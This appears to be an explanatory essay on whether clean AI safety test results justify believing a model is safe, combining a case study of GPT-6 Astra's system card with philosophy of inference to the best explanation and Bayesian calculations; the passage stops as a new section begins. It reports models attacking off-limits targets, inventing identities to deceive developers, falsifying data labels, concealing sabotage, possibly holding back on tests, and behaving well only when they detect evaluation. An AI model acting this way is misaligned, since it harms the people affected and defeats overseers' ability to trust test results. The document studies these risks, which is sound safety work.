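# When partial testing can justify believing that an AI system is safe

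## What is inferred when an AI system passes its tests?

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside examiner runs on an AI system to find out what it can do, or what it tends to do, before people rely on it. Developers depend heavily on evaluations when they decide whether to release a new model. However, the tests always cover only some of the inputs, tools and situations that the system will meet in use. A developer who sees nothing dangerous in the tests and concludes that the system is safe is therefore going beyond the results and judging that safety best explains them. It is difficult to know when that judgment is justified.

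OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 illustrates this inference. Astra is a large language model that can act as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the level of hacking skill the company calls Critical, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. One obvious worry was that it would use this skill without being asked.

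OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, describes a test of whether a model will attack systems it has no permission to attack. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. It then planted a second flag as bait, known as a honeypot, in the surrounding infrastructure, which was off limits but took only about as much effort to break into as an easier exercise. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

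OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, concluded from this and other tests that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning its behaviour fits its developer's intentions more closely. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but wrote that its results on respecting restrictions "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public".

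Astra left the honeypot alone in a certain set of runs, and this is used to infer how it will behave in future runs, in environments OpenAI did not build. OpenAI acknowledges that zero observed attacks do not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world settings, and it revised the card six days after the release to expand on this limitation.

A test that finds no unsafe behaviour gives a clean result. Developers want to infer a safety claim from clean results, meaning a statement that a given system, in a stated use, will not cause a stated kind of harm above a stated rate. Few published conclusions specify all four. "Better aligned than Sol", for example, is only a comparison, and a model can be better than its predecessor and still not good enough. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer. It covers autonomous action by the model that contributes significantly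 to a later catastrophe, excluding cases where human intent plays the central role. However, it describes the risk as "very low but not negligible" instead of giving a number.

A system can also pass with imperfect results. In the system card for the same model, Anthropic reported increases in some misaligned behaviours, including the ability to conceal sabotage, but judged none large enough to affect the decision to deploy. Sometimes part of the support for a model's safety comes from an assessment of a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the company had already assessed Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable overall, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

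Testers cannot cover everything, because nobody can list the situations an agent with internet access will get into, let alone run them. Some tests would also be unacceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that examiners measure biological risk through proxies instead of carrying out attacks. For example, they check whether a model gives accurate laboratory information or shortens the planning of an attack. Time is also limited. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had three days with a near-final version of Astra.

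Even OpenAI's broadest test was limited. The company replayed 54,218 past tasks of its own employees, let Astra produce only the final turn of each, and had another model simulate the tools' responses. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. OpenAI treats these figures as a signal about internal use and warns against reading them as a direct measure of safety outside the company. The uses also keep changing. By the end of September, OpenAI had added to the card an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, for the general point that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

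### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Clean results come from two kinds of test, which support a safety claim in different ways. A capability evaluation measures what a system is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and it separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A propensity evaluation measures what the system tends to do when it has the choice. The honeypot test is a propensity evaluation, since it matters only if Astra could have taken the bait.

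A system's propensities, as well as its capabilities, can affect its performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which would be less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills suggest. In the paper's formal model, the chance of success on a task rises with ability, but a propensity such as risk aversion can be too low or too high. The model therefore gives each task a lower and an upper bound for the propensity, and success is likely between them. Across four propensities, systems with similar capabilities differed in performance in ways that their propensities predicted. The field is young, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which extends the method to further traits, appeared only in October 2026. The EU's code of practice for AI had already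 suggested that developers consider propensities.

When an AI system fails at a dangerous task in a capability test, testers infer that it is safe because it cannot do the harm. This inference depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the system's full ability. Better prompts, better tools or further training can turn a failure into a success, so testers who skip them may underestimate the system.

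Low scores can be hard to interpret for this reason. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported little change from GPT-6 Astra on biological tests, with a slight decline on the tests for the High level of capability and a small net gain on those for Critical, the level above it. Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the best explanation was that the model had sensed it was being evaluated and held back. Differences between the tests might also explain the disagreement, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

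Where it mattered most, OpenAI could not argue that Astra was unable to do harm, because a model at the Critical level can do it. OpenAI had to base its case on what the model tends to do and on the safeguards around it.

### Five explanations of a clean result

When we infer from clean test results that an AI system is safe, we use a kind of reasoning that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. We observe a surprising fact, see that it would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and so have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Gilbert Harman, who introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, allowed a stronger inference, in which we conclude that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. A clean test result has at least five possible explanations.

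1. The system is safe.
2. The tests were too weak to bring out the flaw.
3. The flaw lies outside the tested conditions.
4. The system behaves well only when it recognises a test.
5. The cause is one that nobody has thought of.

Astra's zero on the honeypot test is what one would expect if the model is safe in the relevant sense. OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the company says it built no training environments to imitate this test. On this reading, Astra learned to avoid such behaviour in general, including in new situations like this test.

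A weak test would also give a zero. The bait may have been unattractive, there may have been too few runs, or the grader may have missed something. Sol, a closely related model, took the same bait 55.4% of the time, which is evidence that the bait was attractive. This evidence is not decisive, because a more capable model might need different bait.

For Astra, there is evidence that the flaw might lie elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, put the model in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra attacked simulated suppliers of open-source software, in some cases inventing identities to win the trust of their developers. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when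 they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra therefore attacked outside targets in this setting, although it left two planted services alone in another. AISI cautions that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and that the result is much weaker evidence about real systems if Astra attacks only when it is right about that.

Clean results can also be suspect. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass every test it recognises. Unlike an ordinary gap in coverage, this one cannot be closed by adding more tests of the same kind, because the untested condition is the absence of a test. Training that rewards good behaviour in test-like settings could produce this pattern without any deliberate plan to deceive. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* relays the report's finding that some models can already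 tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

Nobody can describe the last candidate explanation in advance. The only examples are past cases, known because someone later found the cause and named it. It still belongs on the list, because leaving it off would amount to claiming that the other four are the only possibilities. More than one of the alternatives to safety can also be true at the same time, since a test can be weak, narrow and recognisable.

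Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, which predates the present models, lists four ways in which apparent success can mislead. In the Lance Armstrong problem, named after the cyclist who hid his doping for years, a system may be good at concealing bad behaviour. In the King Lear problem, a system may behave well while people hold power over it and differently once they don't. In the lab mice problem, today's systems may be too limited to show the behaviour researchers want to study. In the first contact problem, systems far beyond human ability may be unlike anything people have prepared for.

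Karnofsky's strongest example is a developer who changes the training and then sees fewer deceptive incidents. The system may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at working out when it would get caught. He grants that the last of these could be useful if audits were common enough. Parts of his list are now out of date. He wrote that few AI systems seemed to deceive their supervisors, but Apollo caught Sol falsifying data labels in 36 of 100 runs of one simulated task. The lab mice and first contact problems also concern a different inference, from today's systems to future ones, while the five explanations above concern a single system before and after its release.

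### What an evaluation has to assume

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine what must be true for a capability evaluation that finds no dangerous ability to support a claim of safety. As they describe the usual procedure, a developer works out how the system could cause harm, designs proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back release or further training. If it fails, the developer infers that it lacks the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this inference needs three assumptions.

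The threat models must be complete, covering every route to harm, including any that the system might find and the evaluators did not. The proxy tasks must be valid, meaning that a system has to be able to succeed at the proxy to succeed at the harmful task. If the system could do the harm some other way, its failure at the proxy proves little. Elicitation must also be adequate.

How far a developer can justify these assumptions depends on who would do the harm. If the concern is a human criminal, evaluators can aim to know the routes to harm at least as well as criminals do, and can use tools the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. If the concern is the system acting on its own, evaluators have no human baseline, because the system might use methods no person would think of. It might also underperform on purpose, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current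 way to justify assuming that tests have elicited such a system's full capabilities.

They add seven assumptions for forecasts about future models. The most demanding is that warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does, with enough of a gap in computing power for testers to notice and stop. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, and halt development if the defence is inadequate. The list is useful even to someone who rejects that policy, because each assumption rules out a rival explanation for a passed test. Adequate elicitation rules out the explanation that the test was too weak, and complete threat models rule out a flaw outside the tested conditions. The list has no assumption for propensity tests like the honeypot, where the model has the ability but its restraint may not carry over to real use.

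### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of confidence in an explanation, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The likelihood of an explanation is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. It is easy to confuse this with how probable the explanation is given the evidence. A safe system would almost certainly pass its tests, but that doesn't mean a system that passes is almost certainly safe.

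Bayes' rule connects the two quantities. To get the new credence in a hypothesis, multiply the old credence by the likelihood, then divide by how probable the evidence was overall, counting every hypothesis:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the bar means "given".

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator starts with a credence of 0.50 that a system is safe, 0.30 that it has a flaw the tests would probably expose, and 0.20 that it has a flaw they would miss. The system is certain to pass in the first and third cases and has a 5% chance of passing in the second. The overall probability of passing is then 0.50 + 0.015 + 0.20, or 0.715. If the system passes, Bayes' rule raises the credence in safety to 0.50 divided by 0.715, about 0.70, and lowers the credence in an exposable flaw from 0.30 to about 0.02.

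The clean result also raised the credence in a missed flaw, from 0.20 to 0.28. Safety is still two and a half times as probable as a missed flaw, as it was before the tests, because the clean result was equally likely on both hypotheses. To separate them, an evaluator needs evidence that is more likely on one than on the other. AISI's hacking exercise provided such evidence, because attacks on outside suppliers are improbable if Astra respects its limits everywhere and much more probable if it respects them only in settings like the honeypot.

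The calculation needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, but no one can say how probable a clean result would be if the cause were one that no one has formulated. An evaluator can reserve some credence for this unknown cause, as the 0.20 above implicitly does, but the amount is a guess. Philosophers raise the same problem in the "bad lot" objection, a general objection to inference to the best explanation, which holds that the true explanation may be missing from the set being compared.

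## When is the best explanation good enough to believe?

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen's bad lot objection, from his book *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), is that if all the explanations we have thought of are false, we will choose a false one, however careful we are. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* gives an example. A man hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and his cheese disappears. He thinks of three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank, he is hallucinating and losing his memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but he should not believe it, because he has not considered that there might be a mouse.

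We can see his mistake because we know about mice, but an evaluator who has missed the true explanation of a clean test result may have nobody to point it out.

Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, restated the objection as an argument with two premises in order to attack it. The ranking premise is that scientists can learn from testing which of their competing theories is most likely to be true, but not how likely it is. The no-privilege premise is that scientists have no reason to think that a true theory is likely to be among those they come up with. If both premises hold, the best theory may well be true, but scientists never have good reason to believe that it is. Lipton compared believing the best theory to believing that Jones will win the Olympics when all you know is that he is the fastest miler in Britain.

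Lipton's version of the objection applies even if scientists rank theories very reliably, so that a true theory, if they have one, will probably come first. The difficulty, which he calls "underconsideration", would disappear if scientists knew all the possible competitors. It therefore differs from the general doubt about induction that goes back to David Hume, which would count equally against every safety claim and every weather forecast.

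Lipton points out that anyone who has to act needs more than a ranking of the available explanations. A doctor deciding whether to give a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is likelier to work than any other drug. Scientists need the same kind of judgment to decide whether to develop their best theory or look for a better one. A developer whose tests found no problems has to decide at the same time whether to act on the best explanation of that result and whether to look for a better one.

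### Lipton's two replies

Lipton thought the objection failed, for two reasons. The simpler one is that scientists can compare a theory with its negation. One of the two must be true, so this list cannot be a bad lot, and if a scientist's ranking is reliable and puts the theory above its negation, the scientist has learned that the theory is probably true. An evaluator could likewise compare "the system is safe" with "the system is not safe".

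Dellsén objects that a negation usually explains nothing. Suppose you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A break-in would explain all of this. It automatically beats the claim that there was no break-in, which explains none of it, and almost any other explanation would beat its own negation in the same way.

The evaluator's comparison has a similar defect. Some unsafe systems would pass the tests and others would fail, so "not safe" gives no likelihood for a clean result until someone spells out the ways of being unsafe. In symbols, with $R_1, R_2, \dots$ for these rival explanations and E for the clean result,

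$$P(E \mid \text{not safe}) = \frac{\sum_i P(E \mid R_i)\,P(R_i)}{\sum_i P(R_i)}$$

Comparing safety with its negation raises the original problem again, because the sum over rival explanations includes the cause that nobody has thought of.

Lipton had expected some resistance here and offered an indirect way to compare T with not-T. If a more specific theory that implies T ranks above not-T, then T must rank above not-T as well. But the more specific theory is just T with something added. Dellsén replies that if we cannot compare a break-in with no break-in, we cannot compare a break-in at a stated time with no break-in either. Lipton's reasoning also works in reverse, since a rival that ranks above T implies not-T, so not-T must rank above T too. This doesn't help us assess the leading explanation, because it applies only to theories that a rival has already outranked.

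Two earlier critics attacked the indirect route on other grounds. Wray (2008), in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti-realism*, argued that it could support only a consequence on which two theories disagree, not a whole theory in all its details. Khalifa (2010), in *Default Privilege and Bad Lots*, argued that it would lead scientists to rank one theory both above and below its negation. Dellsén thinks both misread Lipton, who was ranking whole theories and never endorsed the step that leads to the contradiction Khalifa describes. If he is right, the better objection to the indirect route is that negations explain nothing.

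Lipton's other reply is that the two premises contradict each other. Scientists rank new theories with the help of theories they already accept, which guide how they use their instruments, how they describe the data and what they initially find plausible. The rankings can be reliable only if these background theories are mostly close to the truth. But the background theories were once new themselves, and scientists had to think them up and rank them. Scientists who rank reliably must therefore regularly think up theories close to the truth, which we have no reason to expect under the no-privilege premise.

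Lipton's argument depends on what "reliable" means. Dellsén points out that scientists might be reliable at ranking theories by how well the evidence supports them, or by how close they are to the truth. Van Fraassen only needs to grant that scientists weigh evidence well, which they can do even with false background beliefs, because evidence can mislead. When Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents, and it did not favour drift until the 1950s or 1960s. Geologists who ranked fixed continents first weighed their evidence correctly but reached the wrong answer. Lipton's argument needs scientists who are reliable at ranking theories by closeness to the truth, which they can do only through evidence. Wray had likewise argued that the contradiction disappears once we understand what van Fraassen's side means by "reliable".

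An AI system that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested would produce misleading evidence of this kind. An evaluator could weigh the test results correctly and still wrongly judge safety to be the best explanation for them.

Another philosopher, Jonah Schupbach, defended the inference differently, by blaming the list of explanations. He argued that no form of reasoning can be expected to give good results from bad material. Dellsén answers that the man with the disappearing cheese reasons from true premises. The man did hear scratching, and the prank was the best explanation he had, but the conclusion was still improbable.

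A more modest defence is that people improve with training and practice. Mizrahi, in *The Argument from Underconsideration and Relative Realism*, compares scientists with chefs, who can learn to make delicious desserts without a special gift for it. Scientists likewise learn from earlier scientists' mistakes and have instruments their predecessors lacked. This is a fair reason to trust the list of explanations in a mature field. Evaluators of AI systems learn from their mistakes too, but their field is young, and each new model may behave in ways that experience with the last one did not prepare them for.

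### A threshold of explanatory quality

Many defenders of inference to the best explanation accept that the best explanation is not always good enough to believe. The usual solution, which Alan Musgrave proposed in 1988 and Lipton also suggested, is to require that an explanation be good enough as well as better than its rivals. This would presumably rule out the prank, but it is hard to say what "good enough" means.

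Philosophers judge explanations by virtues such as simplicity, the range of facts they cover and their fit with what we already know. Lipton called the overall balance of these virtues "loveliness". Dellsén's *Explanatory Consolidation* makes three objections to the obvious answer, that an explanation is good enough to believe if its loveliness passes some threshold.

One problem is that nobody can measure an explanation's loveliness on an absolute scale. We can easily see that a sun-centred model of the solar system is simpler than an earth-centred one. It is much harder to score either model's simplicity on a scale that also works for the law of supply and demand, combine that score with scores for the other virtues, and check the total against a pass mark.

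Another objection to a threshold is that it would make scientists accept new theories too quickly. If they accepted the old theory, it must have passed the threshold, so a better theory must pass it too. Yet scientists often hold back when an unexpected theory would overturn an accepted one, because the surprise suggests that they may be missing something else. Several British physicists held back in this way from the wave theory of light in the 1820s.

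Choosing how high to set the threshold also poses a dilemma. If it is so high that only the best possible explanation can pass, comparing explanations is pointless. If it is lower, an explanation can pass while a better one remains undiscovered, which is the problem the threshold was supposed to solve.

This dilemma is the most serious of the three for safety testing. Safety is a simple explanation of all the clean results, and it fits with how the developer trained the system. It would pass any reasonable threshold of explanatory quality, even if a better explanation existed.

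### Explanatory consolidation

Dellsén instead adds a step to the inference. Scientists still think up explanations and pick the best, but at first they adopt it only as a working hypothesis. They then spend time finding out whether it beats the other explanations because it is the best possible one. Dellsén calls this process explanatory consolidation, and holds that a hypothesis is good enough to believe once it has passed through this process.

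Suppose that hypothesis H is better than every rival anyone has formulated. H's lead itself needs explaining. The optimistic explanation is that no better hypothesis exists, and the pessimistic one is that a better hypothesis exists but nobody has found it. We choose between them as we would between any other explanations, by asking which better explains H's lead, given everything else we know. In any case worth worrying about, the pessimistic explanation starts out ahead. Evidence may shift the balance, and the inference to H is complete when the optimistic explanation is decisively better.

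Dellsén argues that this comparison can't suffer from a bad lot of its own, because the optimistic and pessimistic explanations between them cover every possibility. This resembles Lipton's idea of comparing a claim with its negation, which Dellsén rejected, but here the negative side does explain something, because if a better hypothesis exists and nobody has found it, that is why H is in the lead.

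Two kinds of evidence can shift the balance. One is direct evidence for H. Any rival would also have to explain each new observation that H explains, so good rivals become harder to construct. After the eclipse expeditions of 1919, for example, any alternative to general relativity also had to account for the bending of light near the sun.

The other is a record of failed attempts to find something better. If a better hypothesis exists and people are capable of formulating it, someone should come up with it sooner or later. Each period in which nobody does is weak evidence that there is none, and the evidence is stronger when people have been actively looking. Over a long history of systematic attempts, this can add up to strong evidence.

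Usually direct evidence and failed searches for rival explanations accumulate together, though the case for an explanation can rest mainly on either one. Dellsén mentions Jean Perrin's experiments on atoms, which several philosophers regard as nearly conclusive by themselves. String theory is at the other extreme, with no direct evidence for its new claims and defenders who point to the lack of plausible rivals. Some everyday cases need no consolidation. If a lock is broken and valuables are missing, it is obvious from the start that no other explanation will be better than a break-in.

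Unlike the broken lock, a clean result from an AI test immediately brings to mind serious explanations other than safety. How far the result consolidates the safety explanation depends on whether these rivals would be poor explanations of it. A pass therefore counts for more in new conditions where a rival predicts trouble than on the hundredth run of the same test, which adds nothing new for the rival to explain.

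Dellsén admits that consolidation shows at most that H is the best of all possible explanations. H could still be false if the true explanation is not the best one. He suggests either concluding only that H is more likely to be true than any alternative, or accepting the risk of error as part of any inference that goes beyond its evidence. That first, comparative conclusion is too weak for a release decision, for the reason Lipton gave about drugs. A developer that relies on consolidation therefore has to accept the risk, and needs some idea of how large it is.

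### Davey's reply

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, argues that the problem of bad lots does not arise for a properly stated rule of inference. Under his rule, we are justified in believing H only once we are justified in believing that H is the best of all the explanations easily available to us, not just the best of those that have come to mind.

Davey describes a man who wakes up to a filthy kitchen, which he shares with two roommates. He is already on bad terms with one of them and immediately blames that one. In his anger, he never considers that the other might have done it. His explanation is the best he has because it is his only one, but he is not justified in believing it. Requiring him to consider a minimum number of explanations would not help, since he might think of seven before considering the other roommate.

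The other roommate's guilt was still an easily available explanation, because it would have come to mind in a calmer moment. Davey also counts explanations that you could find in a textbook at hand or get from a physicist friend standing next to you, but general relativity was not easily available to the ancient Greeks. By this standard, a rival explanation was easily available to a developer if it was already in the published literature or if outside testers would have suggested it when asked. The developer cannot excuse missing it by saying that it never came up in its own meetings.

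Cases in which people have been diligent and still seem unjustified are harder to deal with. In *There Are No Bad Lots*, an earlier version of the paper, Davey imagines someone looking for Bigfoot in a large forest whose wildlife even experts know little about. He searches by day and by night, goes back in summer, leaves hidden cameras and finds nothing. The best available explanation seems to be that there is no Bigfoot. However, he has continually found plants and animals he did not expect, so it seems too early for him to believe that explanation.

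This looks like a counterexample to Davey's rule. Davey replies that the man is not yet justified even in believing that Bigfoot's absence is the *best* available explanation. To be justified in such a judgment, a person needs reason to expect it to survive further evidence. The man might discover that the forest is full of animals that are extraordinarily good at fleeing, and then "Bigfoot is avoiding me" would look about as good as "there is no Bigfoot". Until he knows the forest well enough to expect no such discovery, he can only conjecture that Bigfoot's absence is the best explanation.

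Davey and Dellsén therefore disagree about what a hasty evaluator lacks. Dellsén thinks she may know that safety is the best available explanation and still have too little reason to believe it, while Davey thinks she is not yet entitled to call it the best. In practice, both require a great deal of investigation before belief. Davey saves his rule by making its premise hard to satisfy, and he gives less guidance than Dellsén on what evidence would satisfy it.

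His example does suggest checking whether new investigations keep producing surprises. An evaluator is in much the same position as the man in the forest if they could not have predicted that Astra would leave outside targets alone in one test setting and attack them in another.

### Several plausible rivals

Even when the list of explanations is complete, the best one might not be true. Dellsén's example is the origin of life. The best explanation is arguably that life began with self-replicating RNA molecules, but several others are plausible, and biologists hold back from inferring that this one is correct. He treats this as separate from the bad lot problem and gives it a different solution, which is to infer only what the leading explanations have in common.

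Schupbach, in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, uses Parkinson's disease to illustrate the problem. The disease can result from single gene variants, from exposure to pesticides or industrial compounds, or from combinations of these, so a doctor who knows nothing about a patient's genes or surroundings would be rash to settle on any one cause. Schupbach also discusses what Kevin McCain and Ted Poston call the disjunction objection, that the best explanation can be less likely than its rivals taken together. If one explanation has a credence of 0.40 and six others have 0.10 each, the first is four times as likely as any rival but still more likely to be false than true.

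### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with illustrative credences shows both the bad lot problem and the problem of several rivals. Before testing, an evaluator divides her credence among five explanations. One is that the system has a kind of flaw the tests would catch 95% of the time, so a clean result has a likelihood of 0.05 if that explanation is true. A clean result is certain under each of the other four.

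| Explanation | Credence before testing | Likelihood of a clean result | Credence after one clean result | Limit after endless repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | 0.60 | 1 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| It has a flaw the tests would usually catch | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0 |
| It has a flaw outside the tested conditions | 0.07 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| It behaves well only when tested | 0.05 | 1 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
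| The cause is one nobody has thought of | 0.03 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.040 |

The overall probability of a clean result is 0.60 + 0.0125 + 0.07 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.7625, so the credence in safety after a clean result is 0.60 / 0.7625, or about 79%. Safety is now more than 8 times as probable as the next most likely explanation, a flaw outside the tested conditions, and anyone who simply compared explanations would choose it. But the other explanations together still have a probability of about 21%, so safety is less than 4 times as probable as all of them combined.

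Repeating the tests hardly helps. A second clean result raises the credence that the system is safe from 78.7% to 79.9%, and no number of further repeats can raise it above 80%. Even if the catchable flaw is ruled out, the remaining credences keep the same proportions as before testing, so the credence in safety is at most 0.60 divided by 0.75, or 0.80. These figures assume that each repeat is an independent chance to catch the flaw. If the tests share a blind spot, the credence approaches 80% more slowly.

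Schupbach's own proposal leads to a similar verdict. He allows the "best explanation" to be any combination of hypotheses, including "one of these four", and scores a combination *h* as an explanation of evidence *e* by

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \log\left(\frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)^{1/2}}{P(e)}\right)$$

A high likelihood raises the score, and a low prior, which very specific claims usually have, lowers it. On the figures in the table, using natural logarithms, "the system is safe" scores about 0.02, barely above the zero for a claim that covers all five possibilities and so rules nothing out. Four of the five possibilities make a clean result certain, and the claim that one of those four is true scores about 0.13, the highest of any. In Schupbach's sense, then, the best explanation of the clean result is only that the system does not have the flaw the tests would usually catch. The size of the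 penalty for specific claims is open to dispute, but with any penalty, this broader claim scores higher than safety alone, because all four possibilities predict the result equally well.

To get past 80%, the evaluator needs evidence that distinguishes safety from the remaining rival explanations. Suppose the developer runs new tests in conditions that would reveal the outside flaw nine times in ten, and again finds no problems. The probability of safety then rises from 80% to 87%. If later evidence ruled out both the outside flaw and the possibility that the system behaves well only when tested, the probability would reach 95%. That evidence could take it no higher, because the unconceived cause would still have its original weight of 0.03, against 0.60 for safety. No test can target a cause that nobody has formulated, but a failed search for one is evidence against it. If a search had an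 even chance of finding such a cause, supposing it existed, and found nothing, the probability of safety would rise to almost 98%.

The 0.03 assigned to the unconceived cause is also the hardest figure in the table to defend. If an evaluator moved ten points to it from safety, she would start with 0.50 for safety and 0.13 for the unconceived cause. Her credence in safety would then be only 66% after the first clean result and could not rise above 67%. The unconceived cause would be the nearest rival to safety, even though it is the explanation she could say least about.

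### What consolidation would require of a developer

Dellsén writes about science and does not discuss AI testing, but his account implies that developers need more than the direct evidence they already collect by running tests. To consolidate a safety claim, they would also have to search for rival explanations of the results, and run the search so that finding none counts as evidence.

A failed search for a new explanation of the results counts only if it had a good chance of finding one that existed. Such a search takes money, and the searchers need time, skill, access to the system and its test records, and preferably no stake in the answer. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra. If nobody finds a new explanation in that time, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

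The developer also has to keep a record of who searched for rival explanations, for how long and with what access, which explanations they proposed, and what became of each. Without this record, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer made a hundred serious attempts or none. The developer should start the record before the search begins, because if it writes up its searches afterwards, it can leave out the ones that found something.

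Khalifa favours an account of justification by default and challenge, on which, roughly, a belief stays justified until someone brings a good reason against it. Under this account, a developer that waited for critics could keep its own safety claim justified simply by making challenges difficult. Paying people to look for challenges removes that advantage.

If the searchers find a new rival explanation, the developer can test it. Its credence no longer belongs to the share reserved for unconceived explanations, and evaluators can look for conditions in which the rival predicts trouble and the safety explanation does not. If the system behaves well in those conditions, the safety explanation has survived another test. Finding a serious rival that nobody expected should also make the developer less confident that there are no others, so the share reserved for unconceived explanations should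 shrink by less than the credence given to the new rival.

The search for other explanations also has to continue as the system changes. Past failures to find another explanation for Astra's original test results are of limited use for judging the always-on agents that now run on it, because those agents work in different conditions. Physicists took more than a decade to consolidate the wave theory of light, even though light itself stayed the same. A developer that keeps changing its product will often have to decide whether to release it before consolidation is complete. On Dellsén's account, the product's safety is then a working hypothesis that the developer does not yet have grounds to believe.

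## Why is detective reasoning a poor model for judging safety?

A developer might hope to avoid weighing explanations of a clean result by ruling out every one except safety. The best-known statement of this idea is in Arthur Conan Doyle's novel *The Sign of Four*, where the detective Sherlock Holmes reminds Dr Watson that "when you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth".

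In *Eliminative Abduction*, Bird defends this maxim as a description of some of the best reasoning in science. He calls such reasoning "Holmesian inference" and gives it three premises. The first, determinism, is that the fact in question has an explanation. The second, selection, is that only the hypotheses on the list could explain it. The third, falsification, is that the evidence has refuted all but one of them. It follows deductively that the remaining hypothesis is the explanation, so anyone who knows the premises can know the conclusion, even if that hypothesis seemed unlikely at first and isn't a particularly attractive explanation.

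Selection is the hardest premise to know. Bird reads the word "could" in it narrowly, so an investigator can ignore hypotheses that would be true only if the world were very different. For example, just before the 2008 American presidential election, John McCain or Barack Obama could win, but Ralph Nader could not, although a Nader victory was logically possible. This reading lets a developer ignore far-fetched explanations of a clean result, but not the realistic possibility of a flaw that appears only when the system uses a tool the testers left out.

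Holmes's maxim that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible, "however improbable", must be the truth is dangerous if the list of suspects might be incomplete. Suppose a detective assigns a probability of 0.02 to the gardener being guilty and 0.03 to the culprit being someone not on his list, and divides the rest among the other suspects. He then clears all the other suspects. If the evidence that cleared them was equally likely whether the culprit was the gardener or someone unlisted, the probability that the gardener did it is now 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%. If the detective followed the maxim, he would be certain that the gardener did it, even though there is a 60% chance that the culprit is someone unlisted.

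Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, distinguishes inference to the best explanation from inference to the only explanation, and thinks that only the second justifies accepting a hypothesis. If a hypothesis would explain the evidence well, he argues, we have a reason to investigate it but not to accept it. Suppose two variables X and Y are correlated, and we know that Y does not cause X. Either X causes Y or some third factor causes both. The first explanation is simpler, but good scientists do not accept it for that reason. They look for evidence that tells the two explanations apart, for example by running a randomised experiment, which makes a common cause very unlikely.

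Bird is more favourable to inference to the best explanation. He thinks the quality of an explanation is a good guide to how confident we should be in it, but doubts that we can know it is true until we have refuted its less attractive rivals. On either view, a developer needs more than results that favour safety over rival explanations to establish that a system is safe.

Woodward accepts that unconsidered alternatives undermine an inference to the only explanation, but he argues that scientists can often search for them systematically. Physicists, for example, have described the possible rivals to general relativity in terms of a small set of measurable parameters and principles. By confirming one of these principles, precise tests ruled out every conflicting theory at once. Evaluators have no comparable description of the ways an AI system could be unsafe, so they cannot rule out whole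 families of flaws with one test.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Bird's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, the Hungarian doctor who investigated childbed fever in Vienna in the 1840s. Lipton had used the same case as his central illustration of inference to the best explanation. Bird noticed that Lipton never says what made Semmelweis's explanation better than the others, and he thinks this is because Semmelweis showed that the others were false instead of ranking them.

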